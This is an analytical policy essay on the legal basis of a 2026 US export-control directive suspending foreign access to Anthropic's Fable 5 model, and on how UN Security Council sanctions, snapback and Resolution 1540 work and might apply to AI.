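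Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries such as China and Russia.

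On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned both grounds in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They pointed out that the Act requires consultation between agencies and a public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done either. The government could answer that an interim control is meant for cases that cannot wait, but this would be more convincing if it had then started the full procedure instead of lifting the controls.

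The letter is broader than its second ground. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence might justify refusing customers connected with them, but it does not obviously justify a licence requirement for a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

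BIS's earlier is-informed letters were much narrower. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule.

### Did Anthropic export anything?

Both grounds apply only if an export, reexport or transfer has taken place. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. He wrote three days after the directive, before its text was public, and thought the government's authority was plausible but unclear.

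The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers, so its customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected its foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

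Some answers could also count as technology. If a model gave a user information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyberattack tool, that answer might need a licence, just as an engineer's email containing the same information would. This theory has the advantage that the user clearly receives something. However, it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and most of Fable 5's answers were not dangerous. *Harvard Law Review* adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help make.

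That leaves access, where BIS's own past advice is the main obstacle.

#### The three advisory opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export. According to DeButts (2014), this applies only if the provider does not actually export controlled software or technology. BIS took the same position in a second opinion in January 2011.

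The third opinion covers the service most like a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all the functions of an application on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS decided that the provider exported no software, because the foreign user only sends in data and gets processed data back. A person who asks Fable 5 a question sends and receives data in much the same way.

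The 2014 opinion does leave the government room to argue that using an AI model can involve an export. In a passage quoted by the software industry group BSA, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". An ordinary program mostly returns the customer's own data in a new form, but an AI model can return technical information that the customer never had. The government could fairly argue that nobody at BIS was thinking of this in 2014. Even so, the argument would apply only to particular answers and would not make every conversation with the model an export.

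The opinions also had critics when they appeared. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as he would on his own computer. A control meant to deny someone a capability makes little sense if it forbids the download but allows the use. That is a good reason to change the rule, but cloud companies had relied on the published advice for years, and BIS left all three opinions on its website when it sent Anthropic a letter that contradicted them.

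#### Could access give away the model?

The government's best argument for controlling access may be distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this with its models. If a competitor with enough access can reproduce much of a model, providing access resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

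*Harvard Law Review* counters that the mere possibility that a user might distil a model is not enough to make access to it a release of technology. It compares models with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code that people can read, then convert into object code that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it.

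The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, which a provider can look for. The risk would be a much better reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts than to ban all foreign users, including those who ask only one question.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, calling the letter so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have left Fable 5 running for its customers, but testing this would have been risky with 90 minutes' notice and the prospect of penalties.

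Anthropic had another possible defence, the exemption for published software, since a great many people were using Fable 5. But this defence would have been awkward to rely on, because claiming that the company had widely disseminated the model would have conflicted with claiming that its users never received it.

Sanctions law can reach services more easily than export law can. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so the government would not need to show that anything had crossed a border. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. *Harvard Law Review* considers sanctions law an even weaker basis than export law for a worldwide ban.

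### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS this power. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

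The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is awkward for the government's later position. Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover it. The debate does not prove that BIS lacked authority, since a bill can clarify a power as well as create one, but the vote suggests that members thought there was a gap to close.

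The bill applies to any item under US jurisdiction, including software and technology, although most of the debate concerned Chinese companies renting chips. It could therefore cover a model like Mythos 5 if BIS first established that the model was such an item. The text refers to "a foreign person" without restricting nationality, even though one cosponsor assured the House that the bill was about users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval. The bill would thus settle most of the argument about BIS's power over access but leave largely unresolved how BIS should use that power.

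The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November 2026, when BIS extended its chip controls to rented computing power. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, does not name the Act among them.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

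A court nearly considered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the directive. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

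A week later the department lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, so no judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complaining that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for her client, but the outcome shows how hard such a letter is to challenge, because the government can withdraw it before a court decides and the company that received it has strong reasons to negotiate. Anthropic never sued over the directive.

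### Was it a reasonable response?

The government's case rests on urgency. Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it in cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a similar account that an unnamed official gave Axios. If a model gives attackers a dangerous new tool, a rule that takes months to write would come too late, and the is-informed letter was the fastest instrument available. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the suspicion, common in Europe, that Washington was deliberately cutting off its allies. He thinks the directive may have reflected a legitimate security concern, whether or not the response was proportionate.

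In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. But the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge, and the House members were right to ask whether it had tested comparable models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Since Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, the lack of a published standard made it easy to suspect that officials had singled the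 company out.

Nationality was also a poor test for the danger the government described. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. Export controls separate foreigners from nationals because governments designed them to stop things from leaving the country. A tool that anyone can misuse from anywhere requires checks on what users do with it, and only the provider can do this at scale.

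Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method for next time. Once BIS has decided which technical features of a model cause concern, it could publish an entry under 0Y521, a temporary section of the control list for items not yet classified. Developers would then at least know the standard before they released anything. BIS would first have to express its concerns about what a model can do as parameters that a company can measure.

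## Security Council sanctions: how they are made, monitored and blocked

The US Commerce Department could take Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide because an American company ran it. It has no such power over a model that a Chinese company runs in China. The Security Council does on paper, because its decisions bind every UN member. The Council has used this power most heavily against the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. Its sanctions on North Korea remain in force, and most Council members say those on Iran do too, but the UN no longer has independent experts checking whether states comply with either.

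### From a threat to the peace to a frozen bank account

Before the Security Council can impose sanctions, Article 39 of the UN Charter requires it to "determine the existence of any threat to the peace, breach of the peace ...". The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council has interpreted the word broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Council can then order economic measures under Article 41, such as arms embargoes, trade bans, travel bans and asset freezes, which block a person's or company's money and property. It usually puts the finding and the measures into one resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

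The Council then sets up a committee of all 15 members. The committee's work includes overseeing the measures, considering requests for exemptions and reviewing expert reports (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). An elected member normally chairs each committee, but all 15 members have to agree on the choice.

A government that wants sanctions on a particular person or company sends the committee a name and its reasons. The name goes on the list if no member objects. Removing a name normally takes consensus too, which makes it hard for anyone listed by mistake to get off. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's Al-Qaida list, because he never had a chance to answer the case against him. The Council responded by appointing an ombudsperson for that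 list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

The UN has no customs officers or bank supervisors, so each government has to write the sanctions into its own law, and banks do much of the daily enforcement. A government that ignores its duty to carry out the sanctions faces no automatic penalty, and a permanent member can veto any penalty that the others propose.

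The Council often appoints a panel of experts to find out who is complying. According to Britain's UN ambassador, MacIntosh, in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, such panels advise on how to make the sanctions work, report on how states apply or evade them, and assist the committee. The Secretary-General proposes the experts and the committee approves them by consensus. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the Iran panel had a fixed term, but the Iran committee does not.

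Sanctions with no end date continue until the Council votes to lift them, so one permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing that vote. The United States and Britain had this power over the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. But the Council has to vote to renew a panel that monitors sanctions when its term runs out, and one permanent member can close the panel down by vetoing the renewal.

| Step | Decision rule | What one permanent member can do |
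|---|---|---|
| Find a threat and order measures | Nine votes and no veto | Veto the resolution |
| Put the subject on the agenda | Nine votes; the veto does not apply | Object and force a vote |
| Choose a committee chair | Consensus | Leave the post empty |
| Add or change a name on the list | Consensus | Protect an ally or a company |
| Appoint the experts | Consensus | Reject every candidate |
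| Renew the panel | Nine votes and no veto | Close the panel |
| Enforce the measures | Each government acts for itself | Ignore them at little risk |
| Lift open-ended sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Keep them in force |

### North Korea: ten resolutions and about 60 warheads

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Over the next eleven years, the Security Council passed ten resolutions against the country's weapons programmes, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) lists in its first report. All ten passed unanimously, with Russia and China voting in favour.

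- **2006 (Resolution 1718)** banned trade in heavy weapons and in items for nuclear and missile programmes, and stopped sales of luxury goods. It also created the committee.
- **2009 (1874)** extended the arms ban to almost all weapons and created the panel of experts.
- **2013 (2087 and 2094)** added names to the list and restricted financial services, including bulk cash, that could help the weapons programmes.
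- **2016 (2270 and 2321)** required states to inspect all cargo to and from North Korea and restricted its exports of coal, iron and other minerals.
- **2017 (2356, 2371, 2375 and 2397)** banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and banned sales of industrial machinery to it. States also had to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

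The first sanctions resolution on North Korea worked much like an export control, with lists of dangerous items. By 2017 the Council was trying to cut off most of the country's foreign income. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in the same period, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

The panel began reporting on violations in 2010, according to Dayton Daily News' *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia*. Its later reports increasingly concerned Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. The last report ran to about 600 pages and documented several Russian violations, according to Kenyon (2026) in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*. The panel also noted that Russia had stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022, which made its trade with North Korea much harder to measure. In April 2024 Reuters reported that UN monitors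 had examined debris from a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and identified the missile as North Korean.

By then the panel had only days left, because Russia had vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia had also wanted an expiry date for the sanctions, which would have given it a chance to veto their renewal too. The sanctions had no such date, so they stayed in force. But Russia and China vetoed a further round in May 2022, and the Council has not been able to add to the sanctions since.

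#### The replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's monitoring. The members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. They can publish without anyone else's consent, so they were able to make Russia the subject of their first report, in May 2025. They found that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.

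The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of that year, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). The US State Department later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

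The latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September. A statement by the eleven governments, reprinted as Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), gives its main figures. Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, seven years after the Council's deadline for their return. They earned the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some build military drones in Russia, whose government has used student visas to disguise workers.

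China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. Both countries voted for the ban as permanent members of the Council but then stopped enforcing it, and they account for nearly all the violations. The other 15 or so host countries have only about a thousand workers in total, so governments without a veto appear to be obeying the ban fairly well.

Hacking brought in at least two and a half times as much as labour in 2025. The resolutions restrict coal, textiles and workers, which have to cross a border, but hackers can steal cryptocurrency without a port or a foreign employer.

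MSMT is faster and freer than the panel was, but it has less authority. All its members are close partners of the United States, and it relies on information from their governments and on open sources. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify all the media reports it cites. Before publishing the September report, it warned 35 of the countries it names, and it included substantive replies. North Korea nevertheless accused it of fabrication, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). The findings do have consequences among the members' allies. In October 2026 eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and its workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*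 (2026).

SIPRI (2026) estimates that North Korea had about 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The sanctions did not persuade it to disarm. They may have limited or slowed the growth of its arsenal, but nobody can say by how much.

### Iran: how snapback turned the veto round

Iran's case began in a similar way, with several rounds of sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members and Germany, and in return the Council suspended the sanctions through Resolution 2231. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

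The negotiators solved this with snapback. According to the UN's account of a Council meeting in March 2026, any participant in the deal could start a 30-day period by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran, because a veto can only block a resolution, and continuing the relief required the Council to adopt one.

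Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue sanctions relief, and on 26 September on a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months. Each draft got only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as having been back in force since 27 September.

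#### The dispute over whether it happened

Russia, China and Iran say snapback never took effect. They argue that the three European governments lost the right to use it by keeping some of their own sanctions, siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, and skipping the deal's procedures for settling disputes. On this view, all the UN sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 expired.

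The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. It requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and the Europeans still were participants. Russia and China can appeal to a general legal principle that a party should not benefit from an agreement it has broken. But they would need to show that the principle overrides the text, and no court has ruled on the question.

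The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members, including the Europeans, refused to recognise the attempt. This set an awkward precedent for 2025. The Europeans had much stronger standing to trigger snapback than the United States had in 2020, but governments on both sides of the dispute had now rejected a snapback they considered invalid.

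#### What came back and what did not

Snapback restored the legal duties, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on missile technology. It also restored the committee on paper, but the committee has been able to do little, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It had no chair, because Russia and China denied that it existed. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted the committee's 90-day report itself, and Russia and China objected. In April they apparently blocked an American request to update entries on the sanctions list.

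They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to the agenda. In March and June they forced a vote on whether to hold the meeting, and lost both times by 11 to 2. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions for the time being, according to the UN's record.

The panel of experts meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran never started work. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China rejected eight candidates the Secretariat proposed in April (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States has since pushed for a new multilateral body to monitor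 the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* suggests copying the North Korean arrangement as one possibility.

The dispute also spread to committees that have nothing to do with Iran. By mid-September the Council had not agreed on 2026 chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies, and its monthly presidents had been filling in since January. Its elected members called this the longest delay in the Council's history. One analyst told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for snapback, with implicit Chinese support.

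Iran has not changed its position either. On 2 December 2026 it wrote to the Secretary-General that Resolution 2231 and everything under it had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The last known stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

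Snapback removed the veto from the decision to reimpose sanctions, as its drafters intended. It did not change the consensus rule for choosing a chair and experts or the vote needed to renew the panel, and Russia and China used both.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues. For the third edition (2007), they divided 174 cases since 1914 into 204 observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so both scores had to be at least 3. By this test, sanctions succeeded 70 times, or 34%. The rate was 51% when the demand was modest, but about 31% when the aim was to weaken the target's military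 power.

Robert Pape had already disputed an earlier edition in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). That edition claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted five. He thought military force had settled 18 of the other 35. He found that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4% of cases.

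Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions made a substantial contribution, often alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether they could achieve a major political goal without force. Pape's answer is more useful to a government hoping sanctions will let it avoid a war, but less useful to one deciding whether to add sanctions to other measures. Both counts also omit most cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough, because no sanctions followed.

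Most of the cases in those studies were not UN sanctions. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, studied the Council's own measures since the early 1990s. It divided 23 sanctions programmes into 63 episodes and judged each by three separate purposes:

| Purpose | Meaning | Effective in about |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing | Making the target change its behaviour | 10% of episodes |
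| Constraining | Denying it money, goods or freedom to act | 28% |
| Signalling | Marking its conduct as a breach of a norm | 27% |

These rates depend on the researchers' judgement and a small sample, so the one-point difference between constraining and signalling is not meaningful. The gap between coercion and the other two is more believable, and it is consistent with the North Korean case. For AI, this suggests focusing less on whether sanctions could make a state give up a dangerous system and more on whether they could deny the state something it needs.

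### What the Council could do about AI

UN sanctions lists already include banks, trading firms and shipping lines that served North Korea's weapons programmes. A list for AI could name a developer, a data-centre operator or a chip trader. But the most capable developers are American or Chinese, and either government could keep its own companies off the list by objecting in the sanctions committee. The Council could more plausibly list a criminal group that uses AI for cyberattacks, or a front company that buys computing power for a state under sanctions.

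Defining a breach would be easiest for hardware. Resolution 2397 bans selling North Korea machinery listed in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and chips respectively. On a plain reading, shipping an Nvidia server to Pyongyang already violates UN sanctions, though the drafters were probably not thinking of AI.

The customs code does not apply when a North Korean engineer rents the same server in another country. An asset freeze might apply, because it forbids making "economic resources" available to anyone on the sanctions list, and a government could argue that computing power is such a resource. An open-weight model is harder still to restrict, because the Council would have to forbid its publication, and the states whose companies publish the best models could veto that.

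A UN panel of experts could examine shipping records, company registers and seized chips, and use satellite images to estimate the size of a data centre. It would need the operator's records to learn what the chips were training or whether someone had copied a file of weights. But it cannot search a company's premises and depends on what governments and companies choose to share.

Even good access may not be enough, as the American investigation of Megaspeed's missing chips showed. The eleven governments in MSMT have some of the world's best intelligence services, but their highest estimate of how many North Korean workers there are is nearly three times their lowest. Copies of a file are probably harder to count than workers, who need visas, housing and wages.

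#### Why the leading AI states hold vetoes

The Charter gave permanent seats to the main victors of the Second World War, and two of the five, the United States and China, now lead in AI. The same states were also the problem in the nuclear field, but for a long time the veto did less damage there. The five permanent members are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. They all had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep other states from getting them, so ten resolutions on North Korea could pass unanimously.

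The Security Council could also impose sanctions over AI on third parties if the United States and China both feared the same actor gaining the same capability. But nuclear sanctions did not have to restrain the leading nuclear states. If the main danger from AI comes from the most advanced models, most of the conduct that needs restraining takes place in the United States and China, which can veto any sanctions against themselves.

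The political conditions are also worse than they were in 2006. The permanent members are divided over AI and the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and in early December 2026 they could not agree on the next Secretary-General (WPXI, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*). António Guterres, who leaves the post on 31 December, called the Council "paralysed" in an interview (Global Issues, *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election*, 2026). The Stimson Center observes that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have a role in governing AI.

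#### Five gaps

NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council knows about AI but has not equipped itself to deal with it. The Center identifies five gaps:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
3. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
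4. It has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including the monitoring of sanctions.

The difficulty of establishing who is responsible probably matters most for sanctions, because a committee cannot list an attacker nobody can identify. The Center notes that private companies and opaque systems often stand between a state and the harm. North Korea's hacking shows that attribution is possible, but in that case it was done by governments with large intelligence services, which published their findings outside the UN.

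The uncertainty about Article 39 looks less serious. The Council has called an epidemic a threat to the peace, so it could say the same of an AI system that helped people make biological weapons. Still, settling the criteria for such a finding early would save time in a crisis, and might make it harder for a permanent member to claim afterwards that the subject was outside the Council's authority.

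The Center considers a new AI committee unrealistic because the permanent members would not agree to one. It recommends adapting existing arrangements, for instance by holding regular briefings and asking expert panels to look for violations that involve AI. Briefings take little effort, and the veto does not apply to putting a subject on the agenda. Relying on expert panels is riskier. Russia closed the North Korea panel with its veto, Russia and China together closed the one for Iran, and American diplomats complain of delayed or refused appointments to those for Yemen and the Central African Republic. The Center says the Council already has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them, and the case of the Iran committee suggests that it also lacks the will to operate them.

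#### A snapback clause written in advance

Snapback worked for Iran because the Council had passed the sanctions years earlier and only suspended them. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so the permanent members would first have to adopt measures that took effect only after an agreed event. They could, for example, require all states to stop supplying chips and rented computing power to a government or group once a participant reported that the recipient had crossed a defined line. The measures would start after 30 days unless the Council voted to stop them, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

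The drafters could avoid several weaknesses of the Iranian version. They could say exactly who may trigger the clause and whether a state loses that right by breaking the agreement, since Russia and China built most of their case on this point. They could leave out the expiry date, which in Iran's case fell three weeks after the sanctions returned, or at least set it later. They could also make the monitoring automatic. The Secretary-General could appoint the experts without the committee's approval, and the panel could continue until the Council voted to close it. The Council already lets some recommendations by the ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list take effect unless its members agree to overturn them.

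A trigger would also need evidence that most states accept. For Iran, the IAEA had measured the uranium, and the Europeans could compare its figure with a limit in the deal. No agency with similar access measures AI systems, so a notification would depend on claims by a rival government or the company that built the model.

Better drafting would not give states a reason to agree to a snapback clause for AI. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it applied only to Iran and was part of a deal that lifted sanctions they disliked. Since 2025 they have had reason to regret it. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept a clause that could apply to their own AI developers, so it would probably have to exempt all five permanent members. Many other states would then see it as a way to protect an existing lead in AI.

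A clause limited to third parties could still be useful for controlling chips. A state that has trained a dangerous model needs hardware to run it at scale, and cutting off new chips, spare parts and rented computing power would limit what it could do, even after a 30-day delay. The clause would not stop the model's weights from spreading, because anyone who has them can copy them to another country well within the 30 days.

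## A UN duty on every state to police private actors: Resolution 1540

Sanctions restrict targets that the Security Council has already identified. In April 2004 the Council used the same Chapter VII powers to make a general rule. Resolution 1540 orders every UN member to use its own laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private individuals, groups and companies. Private companies build the leading AI models, so some writers have suggested extending the resolution to AI or copying it.

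### What the resolution requires

After the attacks of September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek the resolution that became 1540, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. Governments also worried that ordinary commerce could supply weapons programmes. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that supplied states' nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a wider concern at the time about manufacturers, shippers and brokers who supplied such programmes. The existing treaties mainly bound governments and did little about these suppliers.

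The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes three duties on all states:

1. They must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
2. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
3. They must control the weapons and "related materials" on their own territory. This means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders, and licensing exports and trans-shipments, along with the finance and transport involved.

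The Council "decides" that states shall do these things, which makes the duties binding. It only "calls upon" states to draw up control lists where necessary and to inform industry of its obligations. Every state must therefore have export controls, but the resolution does not list what to control. The laws and measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", and the Stimson Center notes that countries differ over what is appropriate.

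Resolution 1540 has no target whose good behaviour could end it, unlike the sanctions on North Korea or Iran. Its duties also have no expiry date. The mandate of the committee that oversees them runs until 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*. A permanent member could veto the mandate's renewal, but the duties would remain. They also bind states that have not joined the relevant treaties, such as India, Pakistan and Israel in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

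Enforcement is weak because the resolution provides no penalty for a state that ignores it, and the committee can only report to the Council. The committee's experts need an invitation before they can approach a government.

### Was the Council legislating for the world?

Before 2001, the Security Council had used Chapter VII to respond to particular situations. It first imposed sweeping general rules in Resolution 1373, on terrorism, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Resolution 1540 was the second case, according to *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004). India accepted that the matter was urgent but objected that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for all states, and its representative asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Other governments would have preferred a treaty that all states could negotiate. Pakistan feared that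 invoking Chapter VII might license the use of force, and insisted that the lists of closed supplier groups could not bind non-members.

The sponsors replied that a treaty would take years. A treaty would also have bound only the states that joined. The sponsors also made concessions. The Council held an open meeting where more than 30 non-members spoke, and Britain confirmed that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The drafters removed a passage on stopping suspect ships by force at the request of China and others. All 15 members, including Pakistan, then voted in favour.

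Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst are only partly persuaded. The United States and Britain discussed the first drafts between themselves, and the text changed very little after the open meeting. Other governments could speak but had little chance to negotiate.

Later practice has strengthened the Council's claim that it had the right to legislate. Of the 193 UN members, 185 have sent the committee a first report on their measures, although the resolution only "calls upon" them to do so. Governments that rejected that right would have been unlikely to cooperate so widely. Wuchte (2024), who coordinated American policy on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, recalls no challenges to its legitimacy in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. He overstates the point, since Indonesia and Cuba both raised the issue in a Council debate in 2007.

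An AI version of Resolution 1540 would be harder to defend. In 2004, treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons and restricted the spread of nuclear ones, so the Council was mostly extending agreed rules to private actors. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so the Council would have to decide what is forbidden as well as who must prevent it.

### What twenty years of the resolution have produced

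States have submitted 185 first reports. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). By August 2025, 48 had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution.

The committee also keeps a matrix for each state, a form with a field for each measure the resolution calls for. Its last comprehensive review, in 2022, put implementation at 56%, up by about 6% since 2016. At that pace, full implementation would take more than forty years. The Stimson Center points out that the figure is the share of fields that contain an entry. A law therefore counts the same whether or not the state enforces it.

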